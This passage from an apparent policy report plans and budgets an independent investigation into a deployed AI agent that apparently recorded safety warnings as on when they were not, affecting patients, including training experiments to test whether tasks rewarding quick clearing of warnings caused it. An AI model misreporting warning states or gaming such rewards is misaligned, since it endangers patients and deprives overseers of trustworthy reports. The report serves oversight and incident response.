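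By the end of the second week the ministry should know whether the fault persists when the same weights run on other servers or without the system prompt. If it disappears in either case, the training specialists are no longer needed, which saves 20 days of their time and all of the training runs, or about $140,000. If it persists, they spend the next two weeks on the training records, where they might find tasks that rewarded the agent for clearing warnings quickly. They then train three small agents with such tasks and three without. Six agents are enough to detect only an effect more than about 2.3 times the usual variation between runs, so a null result would be weak evidence that the tasks didn't cause the fault. The interpretability researcher tests whether the model's internal activity differed between warnings that were on and warnings it had only recorded as on.

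The costs below assume $1,500 per person per day, including overheads and teaching cover, and $10 per replay. The other figures come from published cases.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 230 days of work | $1,500 a day | $345,000 |
| AI reading of 500 transcripts | About $308 each, from $400,000 for 1,300 in the Hugging Face inquiry | $154,000 |
| 1,500 replays | $10 each | $15,000 |
| Six small training runs | 9,200 chip-hours each, as for DeepSWE, at $2 an hour | $110,000 |
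| Probes | 500 chip-hours at $2 | $1,000 |
| Travel, secure laptops and a locked room | Allowance | $50,000 |
| **Total** | | **$675,000** |

The total could easily double if the transcripts are long or the specialists charge commercial rates. It excludes the developer's costs for engineers' time, test servers and any retraining of the real model. Training two copies from a late checkpoint, each for as long as Ai2's extended run for Olmo 3.1, would take about 226,000 chip-hours and cost about $450,000. Doing the same with a frontier model would probably cost several times as much.

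The team's 230 working days are about 13 times what the Hugging Face investigators spent on site, but they had only one of the six tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months, or roughly 520 working days. A month should be enough to establish what the agent did, how often it does it and which patients it affected, but may not be enough to establish why. METR has eight weeks for its inquiry at Anthropic. The ministry should therefore set aside $120,000 to keep the lead, the statistician and the two training specialists for a second month (80 working days at the same daily rate).

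### What to arrange beforehand

Without preparation, a team would spend much of that first month on paperwork. OpenAI reached an agreement with outside investigators nine days after its staff linked the Hugging Face attack to their agents, even though the investigators already knew the company well. A university starting from nothing would also need its lawyers to approve the contract, an ethics committee to approve the use of patients' records, and a department head to release the staff. Each of these steps can take longer than the investigation's first phase.

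A ministry can do nearly all of this before a model fails. It could keep a list of 30 or 40 people who have declared their conflicts of interest and completed security checks, so that 13 are free at any time. It could agree standard terms, including the limit on redactions, with the main developers and a few universities. It could also reserve computing time and keep an open-weight model installed and tested for reading logs that contain passwords or medical records.

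New laws will help a little. Starting in January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But these audits check whether a company complies with the law, and the company picks the auditor. An incident team needs a separate power to enter the company's premises, copy records and run the model.

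The people on the list also need practice together. A five-day exercise once a year for 13 of them would take 65 person-days and cost about $97,500, which is less than the ministry would spend on AI reading in a single incident. A developer could plant a fault in a test service and let the team look for it. The developer's engineers should spend at least one of the five days explaining how their routing and logs work.
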